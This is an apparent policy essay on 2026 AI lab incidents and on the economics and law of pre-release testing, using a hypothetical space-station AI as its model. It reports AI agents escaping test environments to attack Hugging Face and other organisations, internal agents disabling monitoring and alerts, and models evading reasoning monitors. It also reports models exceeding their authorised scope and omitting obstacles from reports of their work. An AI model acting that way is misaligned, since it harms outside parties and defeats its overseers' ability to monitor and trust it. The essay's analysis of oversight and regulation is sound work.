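In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. About 700 agents allegedly took part, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into four other services, which OpenAI has not named.

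OpenAI traced most of the activity to a research model it had been training since May or June. In many of the training environments, it had not given agents internet access or a way to communicate with one another. But it did let them install software packages through an internal service, so the environments were never completely closed. The agents eventually exchanged messages on an improvised board and reached the live internet.

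Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google have also reached outside systems during evaluations, as OpenAI's did. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. The Meta and Google evaluations involved the security company Irregular. In each case, the people running the outside systems had not agreed to take part in a test.

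If the limits on a live test fail and nobody is watching, the system is in service, even if the company has not sold it to anyone. It is as though the station company had put its AI in shadow mode but left the controls connected, so that the AI was opening and closing real valves while the engineers believed they were only recording its decisions.

OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of the agents' escape in the preceding weeks, and that during experiments it deliberately left out safeguards that it builds into its public models. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is not a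 count of confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on any of the allegations.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta blames a culture that puts "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both statements could be true, because all the laboratories could be under the same pressure.

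A rush to release cannot be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI did not intend to release the research model behind most of the attack. The case is closer to Uber's in Tempe, where the company did plenty of live testing but had weakened the protections around it. OpenAI has since made training safer by having its agents practise on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

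We can add the danger of the test itself to the launch-date formula. Suppose the station company's live tests were so poorly contained that each month carried a 0.5% chance of destroying the station. Directors who counted only the company's $2 billion would add $10 million a month to the $20 million cost of delay. They would stop testing after 2.9 months and launch with a 15% risk. Directors who counted all the harm would stop after 10.5 months instead of 23 and launch with a 7% risk. Poor containment makes testing dangerous, which makes a longer test less attractive. The company would do better to pay for good containment and test for longer.

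A laboratory's own staff also use its models before customers do, so a late release date is weak evidence of safety if hundreds of agents are already at work inside the company. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta noted that OpenAI had reported in October that agents in use inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. It relies on containment during research. During internal use, it relies on close monitoring and on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

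### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI slowed down after the Hugging Face attack. It stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks that let them execute code or reach the internet, then gradually resumed the work. In August it announced that it had also paused some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries a task many times and gets rewards for success. OpenAI said the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

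It took further decisions of this kind in September.

| What OpenAI held back | How long | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a new model might be dangerous |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | The same |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error |
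| GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model | Never released | Doubts about whether it kept to its instructions |

The model that had worried OpenAI in August was GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that early evidence suggested the model might be "Critical" in cybersecurity, the most serious rating in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

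OpenAI released Astra that month with extra safeguards, then released two cheaper models, announced in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*. In 2024, the company's rules allowed it to release only models that scored "medium" or below, two levels under Critical. But that score took safeguards into account, while the 2026 rating describes what the model could do without them, so OpenAI did not clearly break its old rule. Much now depends on whether the safeguards work, which is harder to test than whether the model can find a flaw.

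During a brief pause in training in September, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, some of them escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws before it resumed training. It said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open the possibility that other routes exist.

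OpenAI had been training again for three weeks when METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that examine AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported weaknesses in October from their review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring records. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

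### Did the incentives favour caution?

AI companies do not always hurry. OpenAI held back a finished model and stopped valuable work while its revenue was rising and investors were waiting for it to go public. Similarly, Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, although its policy no longer contained a pledge to pause.

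OpenAI's August pause looks like a reaction, because it came after the company's agents had attacked another company and the victim had told OpenAI. If Bonta is right that there were signs weeks earlier, OpenAI could have paused before anyone was harmed. Anthropic's pause also came after it had disclosed its break-ins. The evidence about Astra's abilities is an exception, because it came from OpenAI's own assessments and not from a public failure.

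The September decisions are better evidence of foresight. OpenAI detected the configuration error itself and stopped far more work than the one affected training run. It also held back GPT-6.1 because of what it had learned about the model before release.

But by September another failure would have cost OpenAI more than in June, because customers, politicians and possible investors were all watching. The attack had also given the company reason to think its systems were more dangerous than it had assumed. In the station company's formula, doubling either the loss that the directors count or their estimate of the initial risk adds 6.9 months to the cheapest test. A public accident can raise both, so a company that becomes more cautious after one may still be acting in its financial interest. But somebody else has to suffer the accident first, and the effect may fade as people forget it.

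GPT-6.1's faults were also ones that customers would notice. OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A business will not pay for an agent that does things it was told not to do and then describes them badly. Carlsmith made the same point with his example of a robot that kills its owners' cats. But Hugging Face was not a customer for the research model that attacked it. Commercial incentives gave OpenAI a stronger reason to correct GPT-6.1 than to secure a test environment whose failure would hurt only outsiders.

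The pauses also cost OpenAI less than a delay would cost the station company, which earns nothing from its AI until launch. During the 11 days when OpenAI wasn't training new models, customers kept paying for the ones already on sale. The company lost some of its lead, and later some of the revenue that a better model would have brought. A six-month pause would be a much harder test of its caution.

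It is also unclear whether the share offerings encouraged companies to release sooner or to test for longer. A company preparing to sell shares wants to show investors new products but also to avoid scandals. In November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its public listing until 2027, while Anthropic was days away from its own listing. Bloomberg did not link the postponement to safety.

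OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1 and a day after California sued. On the day of the suit, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would begin examining its models and safeguards from inside the company. This arrangement could give evaluators much longer access than the few days testers complained about in 2025, but it came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-6.2.

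OpenAI released GPT-6.2 about 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. If it had started a six-month test like GPT-4's when GPT-6 Astra came out, the test would have been less than half finished when GPT-6.2 replaced that model. Some of the evidence would apply to GPT-6.2, since the two models are closely related, but OpenAI would have to show which parts.

OpenAI's own results for GPT-6.2 were mixed. According to its system card, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it is more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. It also shows more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Thezvi credits OpenAI for publishing this but doubts that its extra monitoring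 would be enough when it mattered most.

These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much OpenAI improved on the version it had shelved. They also can't show how the model will behave in situations that nobody tested. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this general limit on 3 December, when it wrote that it wants to know how its models will behave in far more situations than it can ever test. It now combines fixed tests with monitoring of models in use and with AI agents that search for misbehaviour. Monitoring can reveal faults that the tests missed, but only after people have started relying on the model or agents have started working inside the company.

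## What would make it pay to test first?

The station company stops live testing after 6.9 months because another month would cost it more than that month would save. Lawmakers, insurers and customers can change that calculation by making a disaster more expensive for the company or delay cheaper. A regulator can also require a test before launch. The table shows how long the company would test under each remedy, with the residual risk at launch in brackets.

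| Remedy | No rival | With a rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months (10%) | 0 months (20%) |
| Company pays for all $10 billion of harm | 23 months (2%) | 16.1 months (4%) |
| Customers pay 75% of the full price during testing | 20.8 months (2.5%) | 4.7 months (12.5%) |
| Both of these | 36.9 months (0.5%) | 20.8 months (2.5%) |
| Regulator requires 23 months of testing | 23 months (2%) | 23 months (2%) |

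The right-hand column covers the case where the company loses $20 million a month in contracts until it can offer unsupervised service. The required test works equally well in both columns if the rival has the same regulator, because then the rival has to wait too.

### Making the company pay for the whole disaster

A court can't collect $10 billion in damages from a company that has only $2 billion. To make the company account for all the harm it could cause, a government would have to require it to buy insurance for the full amount before launch.

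If the insurer knew the risk remaining after testing and set the premium equal to its expected loss, the company would pay $1 billion to insure a launch after 6.9 months, when the risk is 10%, and $200 million after 23 months, when it is 2%. The extra 16 months of testing would cost the company $322 million in revenue but save it $800 million in premiums, so it would test for longer.

Insurance encourages testing only if the premium falls as the company tests. If the insurer can't judge the risk and charges the same price regardless, a fully insured company has no financial reason to test live and launches straight after simulation. The insurer could leave the company's own $2 billion uninsured, but the company would then only go back to the 6.9-month test. Insurance would compensate victims, but the risk to them would still be 10%.

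Insurers usually judge risk from past claims, which works well for common accidents such as workplace injuries. There is no claims history for an AI running a space station, so the insurer's engineers would have to rely on the same tests and judgement as the company's engineers. The company would test for 30 months if the insurer doubled its estimate of the risk to be safe, and for 16 months if the insurer halved it. An insurer might also refuse cover at any price, which would turn compulsory insurance into a ban.

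Courts have begun to make companies pay when partly automated cars kill people. A Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the April 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon, according to Insurance Journal. The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek (2026), so it seems to have underestimated what the case could cost. This may be because previous lawsuits over its self-driving features had been dismissed or resolved before reaching trial.

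One economic argument for punitive damages is that they make up for the many victims who never win anything. Tesla's total bill was 5.7 times the compensation, so if about one such victim in six won an award like this, Tesla would pay for roughly all the harm to all of them. Punitive damages would not have this effect on the station company, because a disaster would already have cost it everything it had.

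The case has also been slow. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, but Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that Tesla was still asking an appeals court to overturn it that November, seven and a half years after the crash. If the station company expected a similar delay before paying the other $8 billion, and discounted future payments at 10% a year, it would treat the $8 billion as about $3.9 billion today and test for 17.8 months instead of 23.

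*Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (Kang, 2026) reports that business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce told the appeals court the verdict could stifle innovation. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both effects are possible, because a higher L makes the station company test for longer but would also make it abandon an AI that earned less than the harm it was likely to do. Abandoning the AI is a loss to the public only if the AI was worth having.

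### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes it easier to sue over faulty software. It treats software as a product, and it applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to show that anyone was careless.

Proving a defect in a neural network could be very hard, so the directive shifts some of that burden to the company. A court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, which could include its test records, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely but the case is too technically complex to prove fully. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

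A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This standard is objective, so the company can't plead that it never looked. That gives it a good reason to run any test that would reveal a defect. But the defence might cover a defect so rare that no practical test would find it, and such defects are the most likely to remain after a long test.

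The directive would also leave much of the harm at the station uncovered, even if a court applied it in orbit. Only individuals can claim compensation, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes. The crew's families could sue for the deaths, but the owners of laboratory equipment and other spacecraft would have to sue under a different law. If a liable company is insolvent, governments may compensate victims through a special scheme, but that doesn't give the company any reason to test.

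National governments have to write the directive into their own laws, and many were slow. By June 2026 only Hungary had finished, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline, although its government expected to meet it, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The European Commission had planned a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products too. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that its consultation runs until January 2027, so any change in the law will take some time.

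### Paying for supervised operation

Customers can make testing cheaper by paying for the AI's work while a person still supervises it. If they pay 75% of the full price, the station company loses only $5 million for each month it delays the launch. It then tests for 20.8 months, even though its liability is still limited to $2 billion.

The company also gains from this arrangement. Its expected cost falls from $339 million to $154 million, and the expected harm to others falls from $800 million to $200 million. The company would probably earn nothing from shadow mode, because the AI isn't doing any work. But even if the first three months were unpaid, the company would still test for 20.8 months in total, because it decides when to stop based on the cost of the last month.

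Driverless-car companies already earn money from supervised driving, as Waymo did near Phoenix and Tesla does with Full Self-Driving. Tesla's version is cheap to run because customers supervise the car for free. But customers get distracted, as the driver in the Miami case did.

Poor supervision could cancel much of the benefit at the station. If supervised operation carried a 0.5% chance of disaster each month, the company would stop testing after 9.8 months and launch with a 7.5% risk of disaster, having already run a risk of nearly 5% during the test. A contract should therefore specify who supervises the system and what they can do, as well as the price.

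The price customers pay during the test also matters, because at 100% the company would lose nothing by testing forever. Its customers would keep paying for both an AI and a full staff of controllers. They will pay 75% only if the supervised AI gives them something that human controllers alone could not. In that case, society loses less by waiting, and the 36.9 months in the table is the best test length for everyone. Otherwise, the payment is a subsidy, and a test that long costs society more than it saves.

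This remedy works less well when the company has a rival, because the company keeps losing contracts while it tests. If three-quarters of the customers it would lose signed up for supervised service instead, the monthly loss would fall from $25 million to $10 million, and the company would test for 13.9 months instead of 4.7.

### Requiring the test

If testing is required, a regulator refuses permission to launch until the company has done it, whatever the company thinks it could lose. A rule requiring 23 months of testing would make the company test for as long as it would if its directors counted all the harm.

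The company would have a strong reason to fight the rule, which would raise its expected cost by $162 million. It could spend almost that much on lawyers and lobbyists and still save money if it defeated the rule. Other people would gain $640 million from the rule, but they include crew families, laboratory customers and operators of other spacecraft, who may never meet or organise. A regulator who hears mainly from the company may come to share its view, which critics call regulatory capture.

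Regulators also need enough staff and knowledge to check the work. Those that lack them may delegate checks to the company, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

The rule is also hard to word. If it only requires a set number of months in shadow mode, a company can leave its AI there for 23 months and fix nothing. If it requires a residual risk below 2%, nobody can confirm that figure from a few years without an incident. A more practical rule would list tests the company must complete, such as thousands of trials with a failed pump, and require it to fix the problems they reveal. But engineers would write that list before they knew all the ways the AI can fail, so the regulator would have to keep updating it.

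### When does waiting make things safer?

A longer test can raise the total risk if the test itself is dangerous. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out when this happens for an AI laboratory that pauses development to learn how to make its models safer.

The laboratory already has a model in use, and the model could escape control during the pause. Gan's condition compares that danger with the benefit of learning. The net benefit of one more month is

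mA − w

Waiting a month for more safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe only when *mA* is greater than *w*. *A* is the hazard still to come, *m* is roughly the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and *w* is the hazard of keeping the current model running for that month.

Gan again uses the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the start, a month of learning is very valuable because the current model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. That value falls as the models become more dangerous and less development remains. After month 15.9, waiting does more harm than good.

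In Gan's model, a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, but this isn't a finding, because Gan chose the value of *m* to reproduce a 40% estimate by the AI Futures Project. The model is more informative about how the laboratory should use the pause. If the laboratory moves the computing power freed by the pause into safety research, it learns about twice as fast, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 15%.

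In Gan's examples, a later pause is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons also become outdated. When research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to pause moves from the start to month 9.2. Even then, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 30% to 27%.

In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points, even if the laboratory learns nothing during it. The laboratory's computing power keeps growing while it waits, so it can then move through the later, more dangerous stages faster. This assumes that moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous. If it does, the rush after the pause could cancel the benefit.

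Gan also asks whether a regulator can promise both a limit on monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. It can't promise both if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. At 69% of the assumed productivity, one policy meets both limits. The laboratory does only safety research for a year, then repeats its normal development using a smaller share of its larger computing supply. This policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service, including everything from the first two years.

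Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan describes the scenario's figures as judgements. The model also assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule and that somebody can measure the hazard. The condition doesn't depend on those figures, and it applies to the station too. If each month of testing carries a 0.5% chance of disaster, more testing lowers the total risk for about 14 months and then raises it. A company that tested for 23 months would face a total risk of about 13%, almost the same as if it had stopped after 6.9 months. A regulator who requires a long test therefore also needs to require good containment.

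### Who could require tests aboard a space station?

In the United States, the FAA licenses commercial launches and re-entries, but Congress has barred it from making most rules about the safety of the people on board. Congress created this "learning period" in 2004 so that a young industry could develop with fewer rules. It was meant to last eight years, but Congress has extended it several times and could do so again. It is now due to end on 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) and the FAA's *Human Space Flight* page.

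Until then, the FAA can restrict a design or practice that has already caused a serious injury or death, or contributed to an event with a high risk of one. For most other dangers, the law relies on consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* explains that companies must tell passengers in writing what the risks are and that the government has not certified the spacecraft. Passengers can then decide whether to fly, but the operator of a nearby satellite isn't warned and has no say in the flight.

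People who know the commercial spaceflight industry disagree about whether it is ready for more rules. In 2023, RAND recommended letting the learning period expire, and the FAA said that both the agency and the industry were ready for a new safety framework. In April 2025, an industry committee found no urgent need for one. No tourist or government astronaut has died on a commercial spaceflight, though a pilot died in a test flight in 2014. There have been too few flights to rule out a fairly high risk.

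Even if the learning period ends on time, the FAA couldn't require tests of the station company's AI, because its authority covers launch and re-entry but not what happens in between. It could regulate the spacecraft that carries the crew up, but not the AI that controls their air on the station. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires governments to authorise and supervise private activities in space, but it doesn't specify which agency should do so or what tests an AI must pass.

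NASA may have more influence as a customer. Companies such as Axiom Space are developing stations that they hope will host government astronauts as well as tourists. NASA could refuse to send astronauts to a station until its AI had completed certain tests. Suppose NASA would pay the company $2 million a month, a tenth of the company's revenue, but would never use the station if the company launched early. Over ten years, the company would lose $240 million, more than the $162 million it saves by launching after 6.9 months.

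NASA would have to be willing to walk away, though. It accepted Starliner's thruster problems partly because it badly wanted a second company that could carry astronauts. It might be similarly reluctant to walk away if only one commercial station were available.

### What AI laws require in December 2026

AI laboratories face more rules than a station company would, but few of those rules require a particular test before release.

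| Rule or promise | Position in December 2026 | Does it require testing before release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes, for systems in the uses it classes as high-risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, with most duties starting in 2028 | No set test, but a published report by the day of release and a yearly audit |
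| California SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | No set test |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, in effect from January 2027 | No set test |
| White House accord | Signed by six technology companies in September 2026 | No, and it is voluntary |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI | Only if the company chooses |

The Illinois law goes furthest of the three state laws. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, these companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including those from using a model inside the company. They must also hire independent auditors every year to check that they are following the plan, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs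 landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires only one such audit, when a company first becomes large enough for the law to apply.

The Illinois law would prevent a delay like the one with GPT-4o, whose safety report came out about three months after the model, because it requires a large company to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks before or at release. But the company could still complete the assessment in a week, as OpenAI did, and if it published the report on launch day, customers would have no time to read it before the model was in use.

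Yearly audits may also be too slow. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and at that pace a company would release four or five models between audits. Auditors would check whether the company had followed its own plan, so a weak plan could pass. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the law would force private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News. That criticism is fair, since there is no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk, but it applies just as much to a company that assesses its own models.

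Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger. The 72 hours begin when the company has good reason to believe that an incident has happened. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim, so this deadline would not have given an earlier warning. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape oversight "outside a controlled test", but lawyers could argue about whether that covers a model that has broken out of a test.

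Some duties apply sooner. From January 2027, Illinois will ban companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they are following their plans, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The ban gives safety promises some legal force, but it could also encourage companies to promise less.

Lawmakers have dropped some testing requirements before anyone had to obey them. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a version based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

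Congress has not passed a law overriding the states. The proposed FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk reports, outside audits and incidents. In November, one of its sponsors published a revised outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the party is eager to investigate technology companies. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on the most advanced models, but considers their scope and timing uncertain because a Republican is still president.

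### Small firms, relocation and lives lost to delay

Testing rules can be hardest on small companies. A 23-month test would cost the station company $461 million in revenue, and a start-up that could survive only ten months without income would run out of money before the launch. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), made a similar argument in December 2026, when he warned that conflicting state laws would be especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

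The Illinois law largely avoids this by placing its heaviest duties only on companies with high revenue. But revenue is a rough guide to danger, because a small company can build a dangerous system before it earns much. Paying for supervised operation would help small companies more directly. If supervised operation earned 75% of the full price, the 23-month test would cost $115 million instead of $461 million.

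Established companies may welcome a rule that keeps newcomers out. If the station company already had its AI in service, it would earn $20 million a month while each new rival was still testing. Anthropic supported the Illinois bill and sent representatives to the signing, perhaps out of concern about safety, for commercial advantage, or both. Customers would probably pay higher prices with fewer companies, but in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, fewer teams usually meant less danger.

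CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Because it covers state AI laws in general, it can't be used to estimate the cost of testing before release.

Companies could avoid a strict rule by moving. The station company might save $162 million by registering its station in a country that required no test. Schruers warned that some services might withdraw from states where the rules were too hard to follow. Withdrawing would be expensive for the largest AI companies, because lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up about 40% of the American AI market. Rules are also harder to escape if they depend on where a company sells its product. Under the European directive,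 a victim can sue the importer if the manufacturer is based outside the European Union.

Delay can also lead to deaths, as with driverless cars. Suppose the station's AI would prevent enough deaths to be worth $100 million a month to the public. A rule requiring 23 months of testing would then leave society about $810 million worse off than the company's own 6.9-month test. But if the AI could provide three-quarters of that benefit while a controller was still watching, each month of delay would cost the public only $25 million, and the best test would last 20.8 months.
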